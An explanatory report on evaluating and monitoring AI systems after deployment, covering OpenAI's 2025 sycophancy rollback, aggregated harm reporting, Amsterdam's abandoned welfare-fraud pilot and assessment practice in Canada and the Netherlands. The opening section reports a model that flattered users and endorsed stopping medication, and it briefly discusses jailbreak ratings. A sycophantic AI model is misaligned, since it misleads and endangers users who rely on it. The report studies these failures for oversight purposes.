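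OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a set of reward signals scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings were an imperfect measure of whether the answer was good for them. The hospital software that used cost as a measure of illness had a similar flaw.

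OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like it. Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, with some checks on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test that could affect the launch measured it.

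The best warning came from some of the expert testers who talked to the model. They reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results in other tests and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Sycophancy was common enough to show up among a few users, but the test measured how much people liked the answers, and people like flattery. The harm could also appear after the user had rated the answer. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for leaving their job may click thumbs-up at once and regret the decision a month later. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

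The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so the people in this experiment, who were among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, did not know it had begun. Complaints soon spread online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that the model had encouraged people to stop taking medication and validated conspiracy theories.

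OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the problem quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

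OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release. Using volunteers partly answers the objection about consent, provided that they resemble the people most at risk.

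OpenAI also said it had learned that many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's original release in May 2024. Anyone looking for this pattern could have found it almost as it happened, although forum posts cannot show how common such use was overall.

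### Turning complaints into evidence

The GPT-4o problem was easy to notice because it affected many kinds of users, who shared funny or alarming screenshots of it. If a chatbot gave slightly worse benefits advice to people with a rare disability, the problem would be harder to notice, because each person would see one bad answer and most would not know that it had happened to anyone else.

Dai and colleagues propose a method called aggregated individual reporting. People who use an AI system or are affected by it report experiences they consider harmful. An administrator combines the reports over time to see how the system behaves, and acts if certain patterns appear. Dai and colleagues know of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

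Dai and colleagues take as their model VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. A single report does not show that a vaccine caused an illness, so officials look for illnesses that appear more often than expected. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the raised risk was mainly among younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start could have revealed this sooner.

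Pooling reports can reveal patterns that no single complaint would. Suppose a clinic's booking system serves 1,000 callers, 100 of whom are speaking a second language, and 50 callers report that their booking disappeared. If 20 of the reports come from the second-language callers and 30 from the other 900, the rates are 20% and 3.3%, so the problem seems to be six times as common among second-language callers.

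The calculation assumes that both groups are equally likely to complain. If second-language callers report a lost booking half as often as others, the true ratio is 12, and if they report it twice as often, the ratio is 3. Administrators can state how much they think reporting rates might vary and check whether the conclusion holds across that range, or they can investigate a sample of cases themselves. They also need to reach people who don't complain at all, perhaps because the complaints form is in English.

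Collecting reports without pooling them achieves less. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks to those banks, which have to respond. This may help the person who complained, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from patterns in the database, even though outside researchers have found troubling ones. AI incident databases mostly collect news events involving many different systems, so they are useful for thinking of possible harms but less useful for working out how one system behaves.

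A scheme's effectiveness also depends on who runs it. A developer can look up what it changed last week and reverse it, but can also ignore an embarrassing pattern. A deployer, such as a hospital that collects doctors' complaints about an AI note-taker, can change how its staff use the product and press the supplier to fix it. An outside organisation has less information and can't change the system, but it can publicise problems or go to court. For example, Mozilla recruited volunteers to report recommended YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

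Some problems only show up in records of use, but keeping those records raises privacy concerns. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that criminals have stolen business customers' login details, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. Anthropic therefore keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default, which a hospital or law firm may be unwilling to accept. Anthropic proposes to keep the records in cloud storage that the customer controls and run automated checks there. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without any retention, so Anthropic has for now accepted less monitoring to protect their privacy.

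### Deciding in advance when to act

People who monitor a system need to know what would make them intervene. Otherwise, they may explain away each bad result, particularly when the system is popular or expensive. A useful threshold for intervening specifies a measure, a value and a person who has to act. The clinic could decide that if second-language callers wait 50% longer for appointments than other patients for two weeks in a row, the manager will give those callers a direct line to a receptionist.

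The response to a problem can be milder than withdrawing the system. In the hospital example, Dai and colleagues suggest that if the note-taker tends to get medicines that patients take on a schedule wrong, the hospital should tell the developer and warn its clinicians. They reserve rollback for widespread dangerous behaviour, followed by an investigation of why the tests missed it.

Reports of security problems need thresholds too. After the June suspension, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for rating "jailbreaks", techniques that get round a model's safeguards. It would rate how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. For the most severe cases, Anthropic says it would start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed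 the severity. The company has an interest in showing that the June report was minor, but it tested that claim by giving the same tasks to less capable models, which could also do them. With an agreed scale, the government and the company might have debated how serious the report was before every user lost access.

A repair can also have unintended effects. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards call for a new assessment after each mitigation. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer should add further measures, halt the deployment or recall the model.

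Rollback requires an earlier version to return to. OpenAI had one and could restore it in a day. A clinic cannot go back once its receptionists have left, so the cost of a safe release includes keeping the old arrangement for the first few months.

Even a quick rollback only removes harms that came with the update. Around the time of the April update, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed severe delusions during long exchanges with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun weeks before the update, so Dai and colleagues conclude that it could not be the whole explanation. A rollback would have returned those users to the version they were using when the delusions began.

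## What happened when Amsterdam followed the advice closely?

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam's welfare department applied most of the methods described so far to Smart Check, a system for picking out welfare applications that seemed to need investigating. The department carried out several impact assessments, consulted welfare recipients, tested for bias and ran a pilot. The city abandoned the system after the pilot.

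The project is unusually well documented. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked the city for its code, documents and data, and it complied at once. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back totals, which the journalists had to trust. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the journalists saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

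### What the city was trying to fix

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

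The city had good reason to be careful. Over six years, Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, in a scandal that involved algorithmic risk profiles. The national government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

With Smart Check, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the aim was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city projected that the system would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million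 a year.

The team chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so that staff could see what raised or lowered a score. The 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The team left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model labelled any application that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

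A high score did not by itself lead to a rejection. *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes three steps that employees took after an application was labelled. One employee checked whether the application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The entry also lists separate assessments of data protection, human rights and AI impact, and training to stop staff from trusting the model too readily.

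### Advice to stop

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, the council also considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of fraud and worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control.

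The team removed age and some other variables and carried on. The council had influenced how the city built the system but not whether to build it. Greene and colleagues found the same gap in companies' ethical principles. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but that is also a reason to consult such a council before a project has a team and a budget.

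Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting the model's treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that biases against such small groups would be hard to detect. Elected councillors had less chance to object because they learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

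### Which group did the first model treat worse?

In May 2022 the city ran its first model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, although nationality was not among its features. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

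The city then tested its caseworkers for bias as well, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Whether a model is biased depends on how one counts its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
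| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The third row is the product of the first two. For Dutch applicants, 34.58% × 39.60% is about 13.7%, and for non-Dutch applicants, 53.04% × 33.33% is about 17.7%. A flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. But the model flagged non-Dutch applicants so much more often that a larger share of them went through an unnecessary investigation.

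Lighthouse Reports had results for three datasets (the training and test data, the earlier applications and the pilot) but does not state in its methodology which one these figures describe. They are probably from the training and test data. Dividing 13.70 by 25.86 shows that 53% of Dutch applicants were labelled not worth investigating, so 47% were labelled worth investigating. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants shows that 60% were labelled worth investigating. These shares are close to the training data, in which more than half the cases had that label. However, the figures could also describe the earlier applications, because the false positive share is 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, close to the 30% gap that the city found in that dataset.

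The measures conflict because the two groups differ in how many people seem to be worth investigating. Let s be the share of a group that the model flags, d the share of those flags that are wrong, and p the share of the group that is worth investigating. Then:

- false positive share = s × d
- false positive rate = s × d / (1 − p)

Suppose the city adjusted the model until it flagged 40% of each group and 36% of the flags were wrong in both. The false positive share would be 14.4% in both groups. But among people not worth investigating, the model would wrongly flag 27% of the Dutch applicants and 36% of the others. If p differs between two groups, they cannot have the same flagging rate, false discovery rate and false positive rate unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, but it cannot close all of them while it still flags some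 people wrongly. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. This is a reasonable choice, but as the example shows, it can leave an innocent person in one group at greater risk than an innocent person in another.

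The measures also share a weakness because p came from the judgement of city staff, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes, and the 33.33% in the table is too low.

### The correction and the pilot

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and being labelled worth investigating, so features correlated with nationality became less useful for the model's predictions.

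The method achieved its main goal. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The first model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and this disparity also grew. The city did not notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

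In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the Algorithm Register lists it as running from April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers chose the cases.

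openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. If the city investigated more people and was right about as often, it must also have investigated more people needlessly. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, which is a reason to prefer its version.

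"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results, because the pilot was small. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean that the model wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications, or roughly a year's worth at the pilot's pace.

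The team asked for about 12 more months. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, had made the project conditional on preventing unintended discrimination, and de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule it out. In late November 2023, Groot Wassink told the city council that the pilot was over. The councillors endorsed the decision the following April.

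### Why did the results change?

The training data most likely caused the extra investigations. The model was trained on people whom the city had already chosen to investigate, and more than half of those cases were labelled "worth investigating". In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so a model trained on the investigated cases will flag far too many.

As a rough calculation, suppose the scores were accurate probabilities for a population in which half the cases were worth investigating. A score of 0.56, the threshold, then means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93 gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. An application right at the threshold would then very likely be in order. To keep the threshold's original meaning, the city would have had to raise it to about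 0.94. The real shift was probably less simple, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the share that truly had problems. But Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

A higher threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones, or part of the reversal may have been chance. The new bias was also against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' bias had been. City staff decided which of the pilot's flags were wrong, so their habits could have affected the result, but it is impossible to tell from the published totals whether they did.

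The design of the pilot made these questions harder to answer. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two over the same period. The Pulitzer Center writes that a human reviewed the same applications. Both could be right if employees reviewed applications after seeing the model's label, as the register describes, but then their judgements were not independent of it. The city could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone and compared the two halves.

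### Rotterdam

Rotterdam did not make this effort. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. It referred the top 10% for investigation, and investigated about 1,000 people a year on this basis.

Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city's own evaluation found that it was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. The code included a script to check whether the model singled out people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it. The city says that similar internal checks later uncovered bias it could not remove, so it suspended the model in 2021.

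The journalists tested the model by making two copies of the training data, marking everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and comparing the scores. They repeated this for other characteristics. Being a woman, a parent, young or short of money raised a person's score. Rotterdam did not release the results of its investigations by group, so the journalists could not calculate how often the model was wrong about women and about men, though they could later do so in Amsterdam.

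Amsterdam's model was also biased, but the city found this out within months, after scoring fewer than 1,600 live applications. Rotterdam investigated people for about four years before it stopped.

### Did the careful approach fail?

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the case as a failure despite every precaution. The city spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and ended up without a usable system. De Zwart said the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when, if ever, profiling people is justified. She also wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents.

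The other reading is that the approach worked, since there is little point in running a pilot that can never end in abandoning the model. Instead of relying on test results alone, the city tried the model for a limited time, measured the results by group and stopped when they were bad.

The second reading is right about the pilot but not about everything before it. The assessments and approvals did not stop the project, and the people who advised stopping it in 2022 had no power to do so. The pilot also put people through real investigations after the model had wrongly flagged them. The city had tested its first model on past applications without affecting anyone, and it could have tested the corrected model on new applications in the same way. That would probably have revealed the reversal without sending investigators to anyone's home.

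Stopping the pilot did not make the welfare system fair either. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, still lists fairer treatment and better judgement than staff among its advantages, despite the pilot's results.

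### Those who would not build it at all

Some critics object to predicting welfare fraud at all, however well a pilot is run. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that governments cannot predict it fairly because they have no reliable record of who commits it. They rely on poor substitutes, such as honest mistakes on application forms. Past investigations concentrated on marginalised groups, so a model that learns from them will too. Deleting nationality or postcodes does not help, because spending, housing and even missed medical appointments carry the same information. Amnesty International also rejects the common defence that a model beats random selection, because doing so does not show that the model benefits society. According to van Trigt's news report *Amnesty International* (2026), the organisation wants risk profiling by governments banned, and wants governments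 to stop using it in the meantime.

Smart Check supports part of this argument. The first model was biased against people with non-Western nationalities even though the team had removed nationality and looked for variables that could stand in for it. The pilot fits the argument less well, because the model then wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often. If unavoidable bias is a reason to ban the model, it is also a reason not to let caseworkers act on suspicion. Until 2007, Amsterdam avoided choosing between people by visiting every applicant's home, which treated them equally but intruded on everyone.

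Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, takes a middle position. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she explains that these methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified. She thinks algorithmic fraud detection should be possible in some cases if people do it properly. But doing it properly is expensive, and she suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud.

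Better safeguards may not persuade the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as an example, describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. Members of Amsterdam's Participation Council had wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A mistake by that model would result in somebody receiving an unnecessary letter.

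## Are assessments carried out, and do they change decisions?

Amsterdam completed its assessments and continued the project until a pilot led the city to end it. Learning whether that is typical would require counting how many organisations assess their AI systems and how many of those change their decisions as a result. The first count is easier, and Canada is a good place to attempt it because federal departments have to publish their assessment results.

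### Counting assessments in Canada

Canada's directive on automated decisions gave departments until 1 April 2020 to comply, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*. Departments started slowly, and Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a newspaper report that only one assessment had come in, from the Treasury Board, which runs the scheme. By August 2024 agencies had published 22, by the World Privacy Forum's count. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists one for a veterans' mental health benefit and another for software that recognised travellers' proof of vaccination. Nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. That department may automate more decisions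 than others do, or it may be better at publishing its assessments.

In November 2025 the government released a register of 409 AI systems at 42 federal institutions, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry. Dividing the 22 assessments by the 409 systems gives about 5%, which is not a reliable estimate of the share that departments have assessed. The count of assessments is 15 months older than the register, and 44% of the registered systems were still in development, so their final assessments were not yet due. The directive also covers only systems that departments developed or bought after a cut-off date.

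Under guidance from the Government of Canada (2024), only systems with a role in administrative decisions need an assessment, so a tool that translates internal memos does not. A large share of the registered systems search, summarise or help staff write documents, and 86% are intended for use by government employees.

A system that only staff use can still affect the public. Canada's border agency has a system called Fuzzy Search, which draws on 28 banks of personal information to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Only officials see the flags, but a wrong match could lead them to question the wrong person.

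The true compliance rate depends on how many systems are more like Fuzzy Search than the memo translator. About 160 of the registered systems were in production. If all of them needed an assessment, 22 assessments would cover 14%. About 21% of the entries show that a system uses personal information, and if only that share of the 160 did, 22 would cover roughly 65%. Neither figure is an estimate of compliance. A system can affect people without using personal information, and a quarter of the entries do not specify their data. The public numbers are compatible with anything from widespread neglect to fairly good compliance.

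Das and colleagues cite a count from the Starling Centre at Western University, which found that 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. The World Privacy Forum found more, so the two counts must differ in their dates or in what they include. It is also unclear how many of the 303 tools needed an assessment. Das and colleagues saw few signs of completed assessments in the register itself, but this is limited evidence because the OECD describes the register as an early version with only basic content, which officials assembled from existing sources.

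### What the register leaves out

Public records could also help show whether assessments change decisions if they described the choices officials made, but the Canadian register mostly describes tools. Das and colleagues found that its entries emphasise technical abilities and efficiency and include little on how staff learn to use a system, how they should interpret its output or when they should overrule it. Some entries describe a system as a pilot or an experiment, which gives the reader some warning. Others present it as accurate and reliable, and many do not mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classifying cases, where some errors are inevitable.

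A reader of the register cannot tell whether officers may ignore a Fuzzy Search flag or must carry out a check when they receive one. If an assessment had led the agency to choose one over the other, that would be an important change, but the register would not show it. Chinook, which the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, is not listed under that name, despite widespread concerns about it. It may be listed under another name, but someone looking for Chinook would not find it.

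Das and colleagues argue that a register like this offers the appearance of accountability but no means to contest anything. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the first. They studied the register's descriptions of systems, not the systems themselves or the people who run them, so a department whose entries lack detail may still train its staff well. The fields they list include a system's users, vendor, data sources and results, so officials may just have filled in the form they were given.

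Published peer reviews could reveal more about whether assessments change decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department that needs a peer review to publish it, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production. Anyone could then compare the reviewer's criticisms with the system the department launched.

The assessments seem to have improved. Officials who oversee the scheme told the World Privacy Forum that IT departments often carried out the early ones alone, and that assessments got better once legal and subject experts joined, notably at the immigration department. These officials have an interest in the scheme's success, but their explanation is plausible, because a programmer may not know what happens to an applicant whose file is given low priority.

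### What happens inside companies

Companies are harder to study because most of the evidence is private. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) draws on a workshop, meetings and interviews in which the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, consulted more than 60 unnamed companies. Many of them assess a system several times, for example before a team may start building it, around the launch, and after any significant change. Most consider unintended uses as well as intended ones.

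The sample probably makes company practice look better than it is. The Forum recruited largely from its own members, many of them senior privacy staff at leading organisations, and companies that do no assessments had little reason to take part. Berrick also writes of "many" or "some" companies without giving numbers.

Even these companies have trouble getting the facts they need. A firm that builds a product on another developer's model may ask what data the model was trained on and what tests were run, but the developer may refuse to say for commercial reasons. Its sales staff may not know, and with very large training datasets, perhaps nobody does. One company had some success by pointing to its legal obligations and to the developer's reputation, but Berrick doubts that this works everywhere.

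Companies also find it hard to know whether their mitigations work. A company usually estimates the risk without safeguards, adds safeguards, then estimates the remaining risk and compares it with the amount it is willing to accept. Berrick argues that this comparison is difficult because some risks are partly a matter of judgement, many have no standard measure, and the setting in which people use a system can differ from the one in which the company tested it. For instance, a chatbot might produce far fewer stereotypes in tests after a fix, but users might then talk to it in ways the testers never tried.

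How much risk a company will accept also depends on the kind of risk. One company told the Forum that it had no tolerance for cybersecurity risks but was more willing to accept the risks of lending to teenagers. Many companies use assessments partly to protect themselves, for example against leaks of trade secrets. An assessment can therefore change a decision for reasons that have little to do with the people the system affects.

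Berrick reports that when an assessor concludes that a use of AI is very risky, market pressure can lead the company's leaders to resist the advice and ask for risk management measures instead. This is reasonable if the measures work. But if nobody can tell whether they work, leaders can answer almost any warning with another safeguard and never have to stop the project. Berrick does not report how often leaders resist such advice, or how many projects the companies dropped after an assessment. Several of the companies have committees that review high-risk uses, and sometimes the chief executive decides, so they have a way to refuse a project.

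### Fifteen Dutch pilots

The Dutch government tested one assessment more directly, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which Utrecht University had developed for the interior ministry in 2021. In 2023 the ministry paid for outside supervisors to guide 15 organisations through it, including municipalities, provinces, the tax administration and the military police. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

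Each organisation chose an algorithm and brought together people with legal, technical and policy roles, usually for about five hours over two or three days. A moderator asked them about the algorithm's purpose, its data, its workings and the rights it might affect, while someone typed the answers on a shared screen. If the group concluded that the algorithm was unnecessary or harmed rights disproportionately, the organisation had reason to revise or stop it. A favourable conclusion did not mean the organisation should go ahead.

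Participants liked the process, including some who had expected not to. They said they gained new insights from colleagues in other roles and better understood why fundamental rights mattered. They also found the process slow and wanted a shorter version.

Straatman and colleagues are vague about what the assessments changed, and they do not name any algorithm that an organisation altered or abandoned. One participant said that FRAIA had revealed things the organisation needed to act on, even outside the project. Groups that ran out of time drew up follow-up actions. In some cases the discussion raised ethical problems serious enough that the organisation had to take the case back to the people responsible, even though no fundamental right was at stake.

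They were not in a good position to find one. The Utrecht supervisors, who ran about half of the pilots, did not normally have access to the completed documents. The evaluation took place soon after the last session, before most changes could have happened. Its questionnaire covered what participants thought of the process and what they planned to do with the results, but included no direct questions about decisions.

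The timing also made a refusal unlikely. Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already developed or were using, and checked in retrospect whether they had dealt with the risks. Some had not worked out beforehand what the assessment was for, or whether they would use it to decide if the project should proceed. An outside developer pointed out that assessing early is also difficult, because many questions have no clear answer yet. This is the Collingridge dilemma on the scale of a single project, and it suggests assessing twice, as Canada does.

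The sample is skewed towards organisations that were willing to take part. The ministry first invited only municipalities, got too few applications, widened the invitation and still struggled to fill the places. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers were less likely to bring a controversial algorithm. The university was also evaluating its own tool, in a project meant partly to promote it. Even under these favourable conditions, the pilots produced no documented change to an algorithm, so they are better evidence that FRAIA starts useful conversations than that it changes decisions.

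### Why organisations stop

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, started instead with systems that organisations had given up and examined why, using two very different samples.

For the first, they searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 described the organisation's response with a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal". They removed cases that did not involve AI or where the organisation had only updated or paused the system, which left 91 abandonments. In 77 of these (85%), the system was already in use. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91, and resource constraints to four.

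For the second sample, they surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that the organisation continued although the respondent thought it should have stopped. They could give several reasons for each:

| Reason to stop | Abandoned systems (12) | Continued systems (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 11 | 3 |
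| Organisational dynamics, such as changed priorities | 8 | 1 |
| Resource constraints | 6 | 3 |
| Feedback from stakeholders | 6 | 2 |
| Ethical concerns | 3 | 0 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 1 | 0 |

Ethical concerns appear in 89% of the public cases and 18% of the practitioners' cases. Much of this gap comes from how each sample was collected. An incident database records harm and controversy, so almost every case in it raises an ethical concern. Its contributors rely on public reports, which usually appear once a system is in use, and they cannot see a company's budget or internal disagreements. They would usually miss a model that a team dropped after three months because the data were unusable.

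The survey covers those cases, since only one of the 12 abandoned systems, a chatbot for people applying to a public assistance programme, had reached deployment. But 28 people who answered a call on LinkedIn, Slack and mailing lists do not represent the industry. They may have found technical failures easier to remember or admit than ethical doubts. Engineers may also not know why a manager cancelled their project.

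The reasons that organisations give can also be misleading. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, worried about misinformation, but when the university withdrew the model, its spokesperson mentioned the cost of maintaining it. Cost may have been the real reason, or the university may have mentioned it because it was less embarrassing. Chappidi and Singh conclude from such cases that someone who cannot win an ethical argument might do better by estimating the cost of a lawsuit.

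None of the respondents gave an ethical reason for stopping the five continued systems, so these cases do not show companies overriding ethical objections. The respondents' concerns were more ordinary. One practitioner, for example, warned that a system for extracting details from leases might invent some of them, but the client wanted a solution that used AI. A reviewer who looked only for ethical problems could have missed all five cases.

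Most respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to build a system. This may be the survey's most useful finding about assessments, because an assessment can hardly change a decision that nobody consciously makes. One respondent had abandoned a project at the evaluation stage after the team realised that a colleague's favourite method was not scientifically rigorous, which someone could have asked about in the first week.

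### Pressure from outside

Johnson and colleagues (2024) examined how public controversies end the use of a system. According to Chappidi and Singh's summary, the study covers 40 public cases and finds that campaigns to abandon an algorithm tend to go through the same six stages. People outside the organisation play a large part, for instance by spreading criticism. The process is reactive and mostly concerns systems already in use, by which point an impact assessment should already be complete.

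In the incident cases, the pressure to change decisions comes from outside the organisation. Users and people whose data a system holds complain on social media, civil rights and privacy groups criticise the system, and newspapers and think tanks investigate it. In many cases, data protection or anti-discrimination law adds to the pressure. These critics can succeed where internal reviewers fail because the organisation cannot ask them to propose a mitigation instead of objecting. But they can act only on harms that somebody has noticed.

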